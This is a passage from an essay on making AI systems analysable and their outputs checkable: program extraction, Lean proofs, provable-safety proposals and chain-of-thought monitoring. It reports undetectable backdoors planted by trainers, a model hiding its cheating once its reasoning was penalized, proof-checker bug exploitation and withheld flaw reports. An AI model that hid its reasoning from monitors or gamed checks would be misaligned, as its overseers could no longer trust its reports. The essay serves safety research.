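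Cryptographers already reason this way, as they did about the S-box of Kuznyechik, whose structure was far too unlikely to be an accident.

To use the idea for networks, one needs to know what a network without hidden reasons looks like. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) proved that very wide networks with random weights give almost independent outputs for different inputs exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU doesn't, because it is never negative and averages about 0.4. This shared average makes unrelated inputs produce similar outputs. In a standard random network without bias terms, two inputs with a correlation of 0 have a correlation of about 0.32 after one ReLU layer and 0.49 after two. Subtracting 0.4 from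 every ReLU output removes the effect. The researchers propose random networks with zero-average activations as a test case for the conjecture, much as cryptographers compare a cipher with a random shuffling.

Even if the principle is true, it doesn't cover small coincidences, as Jacob Hilton of ARC explains in a comment. Ten bits can describe about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true for no reason. Hilton wants an explanation only when there are many more than that. A language model may avoid a particular bad answer partly because thousands of small irregularities in its weights happen to cancel. Gross's group ran into this problem in much smaller networks, where it made their shorter proofs nearly worthless.

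The conjecture is also only that an explanation exists, not that anyone can find it. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* reports that Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant behaviour in some simple networks so that no efficient inspection will find it. Whether this extends to modern deep networks is an open question. Honest developers could keep records of how they trained a model, but those records wouldn't contain the explanation.

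Finally, an explanation of a network could be as large as the network and just as hard to understand, according to ARC's *Competing with sampling*. ARC plans to give the explanation to an algorithm that estimates how often the network would do something harmful, ideally more accurately than running the network on random prompts with the same amount of computation. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* puts the hoped-for size at about a trillion numbers for a network with a trillion weights. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director calls the search for such explanations an "ambitious bet". If it succeeded, people could make claims about a network that nobody understands, but they would have to trust the algorithm that checked them, whereas a person can check the argument for AES by hand in an afternoon.

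## Using opaque models to produce analyzable results

Design for analysis can also apply to a network's results rather than to the network itself. A developer trains the most capable model they can, leaves its weights unexplained, and accepts only results that someone can check without trusting the model. This works when checking a result is much easier than finding it. If a model factored a 600-digit number, a computer could confirm the answer in a fraction of a second by multiplying the factors, however the model had found them.

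This approach avoids most of the loss of ability that comes with readable architectures, but the check covers only the result. The value of the approach depends on what the check establishes and what people still have to take on trust.

### Programs extracted from networks

One kind of checkable result is a program that replaces the network. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, describe a method called MIPS that turns small recurrent networks into Python code. Such a network updates a hidden state *h* with each item of a list:

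*hᵢ* = *f*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *xᵢ*), *yᵢ* = *g*(*hᵢ*),

where *x* is the input, *y* the output, and *f* and *g* are small MLPs. MIPS has four steps:

1. It trains networks of different sizes and keeps the smallest one that gets every test example right.
2. It simplifies the weights without changing the outputs. When *f* is linear, one can multiply the hidden state by any reversible matrix and adjust the other weights to compensate, so training leaves an arbitrary matrix mixed into the weights. MIPS looks for a version with simpler weights and rounds those that are almost whole numbers.
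3. It looks for discrete values in the hidden states. Four tight clusters can stand for two bits. The values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they can stand for the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. It tabulates *f* and *g* on these discrete values and searches for the shortest formula that reproduces each table.

The second step can make a large difference. For a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without simplification produced a program with five variables and constants such as 480 and 187. With simplification, it produced a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them.

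Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 tasks that a network had learned perfectly, and it found a correct program for 32. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model given only example inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. Much stronger language models have appeared since. The researchers also acknowledged that their benchmark couldn't show that MIPS was better than language models, because they can write far more complicated programs than these tasks require.

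All the networks were tiny, with hidden states of between 1 and 81 numbers. None of the 32 networks that MIPS converted successfully had more than seven. It failed on the networks for addition modulo 8, with 67 numbers, and for reducing a greyscale image to black and white, with 81. It also failed on some small networks. Sometimes a few wrong entries in a table made the search for a formula fail, and sometimes the network stored a continuous quantity that had no discrete values to find.

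The extracted program for adding two binary numbers keeps a carry bit. At each position it XORs the two input bits with the carry to get the output, and sets the new carry to 1 if at least two of the three bits are 1. This is the standard method, which the network had learned from examples. The researchers then proved the program correct in Dafny, a programming language that can check whether a program meets a stated condition on all inputs.

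Their proof covers ten-bit numbers, which form only about a million pairs, so a laptop could have tried them all in about a second. But the central step of the proof, which shows that the carry is right after each position, works for numbers of any length. Someone had to convert the Python program to Dafny and write the conditions by hand. A user therefore has to trust that conversion, the Dafny checker and the definition of addition, but not the network or MIPS.

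Max Tegmark, who worked on MIPS, called the adder "a toy example" in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, but took it as a sign that provable safety is possible. He proposed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, just as drugs are illegal without them. Drug companies get their bounds from clinical trials, so the comparison supports requiring good statistics more than requiring proofs.

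### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematical proofs are the most developed example of checkable results. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a small program, called the kernel, can check every step. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a mathematician or an opaque model wrote it.

In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems, written for human readers. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts then judged at least five of the attempts likely to be correct, but found an error in one that OpenAI had been confident about.

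In August OpenAI released proofs for ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, this time with Lean versions. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files never use the word "sorry", which marks an unproved step. Readers also have to check which axioms a proof uses, since an extra axiom can hide a gap.

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and on 6 October published 722 manuscripts that it produced. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others. Lean would catch such an error in any argument that someone had faithfully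 translated into it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, and worries mainly about the ones without a Lean proof.

### What a checked proof leaves open

Readers have to check that the formal statement is the one they care about. Lean's conventions can surprise them. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* is false for *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. The model may also have written the formal statement itself. AxiomProver, a system from the startup Axiom Math, translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then proves the translation, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Comparing the Lean statement with the original problem is usually much less work than reading the proof.

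The written proof can also differ from the formal one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge, compares OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and finds places where the paper claims more than the code proves. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still believes the code contains a valid solution, and that OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but mathematicians who want to learn from the paper can't rely on the Lean check to guarantee that its written argument is correct.

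A correct proof may also be impossible for people to follow. In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues used a computer to settle a question about colouring whole numbers. The proof took up 200 terabytes, so other programs can check it but nobody can read it. Some of OpenAI's manuscripts are short enough to read but badly written. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calling some of them AI garbage, and mentions a mathematician who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A checked proof makes people almost certain of one claim, but an argument like the one for AES also helps them derive other claims and design other ciphers.

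People also have to trust the kernel. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in 2019 that about one critical bug a year had been found in Coq, an older system of the same kind. Mathematicians rarely run into such bugs by accident. But training that rewards a model for passing the check favours any proof that passes, including one that exploits a bug, much as OpenAI's boat-racing program learned to collect points without finishing the race. Running each proof through several independently written checkers makes it less likely that an invalid proof will be accepted.

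None of this helps if the proof is secret. In late October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous open problem in mathematics. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so outsiders could not check the claim.

### Verified programs

Programmers can use similar proofs to show that a program meets its specification on every input. In 2009 a team in Sydney completed one for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof covered roughly 8,700 lines of code and took about 20 person-years, and few companies are willing to commit that much labor. AI models could do much of this work. In 2024 Chloe Loughridge, another of MIPS's developers, and her colleagues tested language models on more than 750 Dafny programs from which they had removed the hints that the checker needs.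 The best model supplied working hints for 68% of them. The mathematical results since then suggest that current models would do considerably better.

Ciphers suit this method well because their specifications are exact. The AES standard fixes the output for every key and block. An opaque model could write a faster version of AES-128, and a checker could confirm that the code gives the right output for all 2²⁵⁶ combinations of key and block, without anyone having to understand it. Since 2017, Firefox has included cryptographic code that people verified in a similar way.

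But a proof about outputs doesn't cover anything else the program does. In 2005 Daniel Bernstein recovered an AES key from a server that computed the cipher correctly. The time its table lookups took depended on the key, and he measured the delays. Some verified libraries now rule out such leaks because their developers added a timing requirement to the specification. A company that lets an opaque model write its software has to think of such requirements in advance, since the model may produce code that no programmer would have written.

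### Proofs before actions

In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee proposed that a computer should accept a program from a stranger only if it comes with a proof that it obeys safety rules, such as never using another program's memory. The stranger has to find the proof, so the computer only has to check it. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose treating an AI's actions the same way. They argue that people can demand a safety proof even from an AI they don't understand, because no AI, however intelligent, can prove something false. They call this the only path to AGI that is guaranteed to be safe and under control.

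*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model. The group argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to provide such evidence, as builders of critical infrastructure already do.

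Suppose an AI controls a 100 kilowatt-hour battery and must keep it between 10% and 90% full. The battery is 60% full, and the AI proposes charging it at 25 kilowatts for an hour. The world model says that the charge will rise by 25 kilowatt-hours, to 85%, so the proof takes one line of arithmetic. But if the battery has aged and now holds only 80 kilowatt-hours, it contains 48 at the start and 73 at the end, which is 91%. The proof is correct and the battery still exceeds the limit. In general,

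P(harm) ≤ *ε* + P(the world model is wrong in a way that matters),

where *ε* is the proven limit on the probability of harm if the model is right. If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in such a way, lowering *ε* from one in a million to one in a billion makes almost no difference.

Andrew Dickson's critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), focuses on this second term. He points out that proofs apply to fully specified systems of rules, whereas physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules. Even if they did, a prover would need accurate data about the current state of the world. He finds it puzzling that advocates of provable safety mostly ignore limits that engineers have known about for decades. Chip makers, for example, prove that arithmetic circuits are correct but still rely on simulation to test a whole chip.

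Supporters of provable safety reply that better AI will make both modelling and proving much easier, and that more dangerous opponents will make the effort worthwhile. The first point is convincing for proofs, as the results in mathematics show, but less so for world models. A program can check a proof, but only measurements can show whether a model of a battery or a human body is accurate. Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), worries that the next revision of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant, though an old battery or a faulty sensor is more likely to cause trouble. Zac Hatfield-Dodds takes a middle position in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He likes formal verification and wants researchers to pursue a range of methods, but thinks that many papers claim far too much for it.

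The largest practical attempt is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to its current director, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields. In June 2025 ARIA offered £18 million to a single team that would develop the machine learning. That November it cancelled this part of the programme. According to ARIA (2025), the programme would probably have selected no team, because its leaders now expected commercial models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway.

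Since May 2026 the programme has concentrated on a wider set of tools and on cybersecurity, although ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still lists electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials as possible uses. Software and computer chips are a sensible place to start, since people design them and can describe them exactly. ARIA's decision is little evidence of whether anyone can build a good enough model of a hospital or an economy.

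### Reasoning that people can read

Many language models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they answer. A person or a second model can check this text for signs that the first model is planning something harmful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written jointly by researchers from competing AI companies, governments and universities, calls such monitoring a new but fragile opportunity for safety.

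A model's chain of thought is informative because a standard transformer can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token. To solve a hard enough problem, it has to write down intermediate results and use them later, so the text is a necessary part of the computation. It can solve easy problems without writing down any intermediate results. A developer who relies on the chain of thought would therefore also have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without one, as *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) points out.

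No tool checks a chain of thought the way Lean checks a proof. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes asking a language model to rate a chain of thought's legibility (how easily a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These ratings show whether the written argument is complete, but the model might still have reached its answer in another way.

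Training can make the reasoning text less reliable. Automated graders score a model's answers during training. If they also scored its reasoning, they would reward text that looks harmless, whether or not the model behaved better. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalizing a model for suspicious reasoning could lead it to keep cheating on its tasks without mentioning it. OpenAI therefore hides the reasoning from its graders, giving up a useful training signal to keep the text informative. This is design for analysis in the cipher designers' sense. It protects the text only partially, since training on the answers still changes the reasoning that leads to them.

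A network's architecture also affects how easily people can analyze it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that part of GPT-6 Astra passes its numbers through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. Studies have found that this design uses 50% to 90% less computing power, but the repeated passes leave no text to read. AES also repeats one round, but the repetition helps analysts because they understand the round.

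Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Several critics were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the design further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical requirements.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's safety card, as quoted by Gizmodo, calls the decrease "substantial". The evidence came mostly from adversarial tests. OpenAI said that preserving monitorability is still a core goal of its research, and that it also needs ways to audit models that don't depend on the chain of thought. In the same overview, it reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious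 misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. If the flagging process relied on the models' reasoning, the lower count is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems.

### Which tasks have checkable results

A task has a checkable result if people can state in advance what counts as a right answer and checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. Many useful tasks only partly meet these conditions.

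| Task | What a check can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring a number | The factors are right | Nothing important |
| Proving a theorem | The formal statement is true | Whether it is the intended statement |
| Making a school timetable | No teacher has two classes at once | Whether the rules cover everything the school wants |
| Finding flaws in a program | Each reported flaw is real | Flaws that the model missed or withheld |
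| Advising a patient | Doses are within limits and cited studies exist | Whether the advice suits the patient |
| Running a project for a month | Spending and access stayed within limits | Most of what the AI did |

A model that searches software for flaws can prove that one exists by supplying an input that crashes the program. Anyone can check this by running the program on that input. But a company that fixes every reported flaw still doesn't know whether the model found others and didn't report them. To rule that out, it would need a proof that the program has no flaws of a given kind, which is much harder to produce.

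The same problem is worse for advice. A program can check the arithmetic in a financial plan, but the plan's quality depends on which risks it mentions, how much weight it gives them and what the client wants from life. Even a plan with only true statements can mislead. A client can get a second opinion, but that is also advice and is hard to check for the same reasons.

For actions, much depends on whether a rule that holds at each step also holds over a long sequence. If every action keeps the battery's charge between 10% and 90%, then so does any number of actions, as long as the world model is right. Other rules don't extend to sequences so easily. An AI agent may have permission to read customer records and to send email, and neither action is harmful alone, but together they can leak the records. A developer who thinks of this can forbid sending email after reading a record. But an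 agent that works for weeks with general instructions can combine actions in far more ways than anyone could list, and no theorem like the one for AES extends what people know about a few steps to all those combinations.
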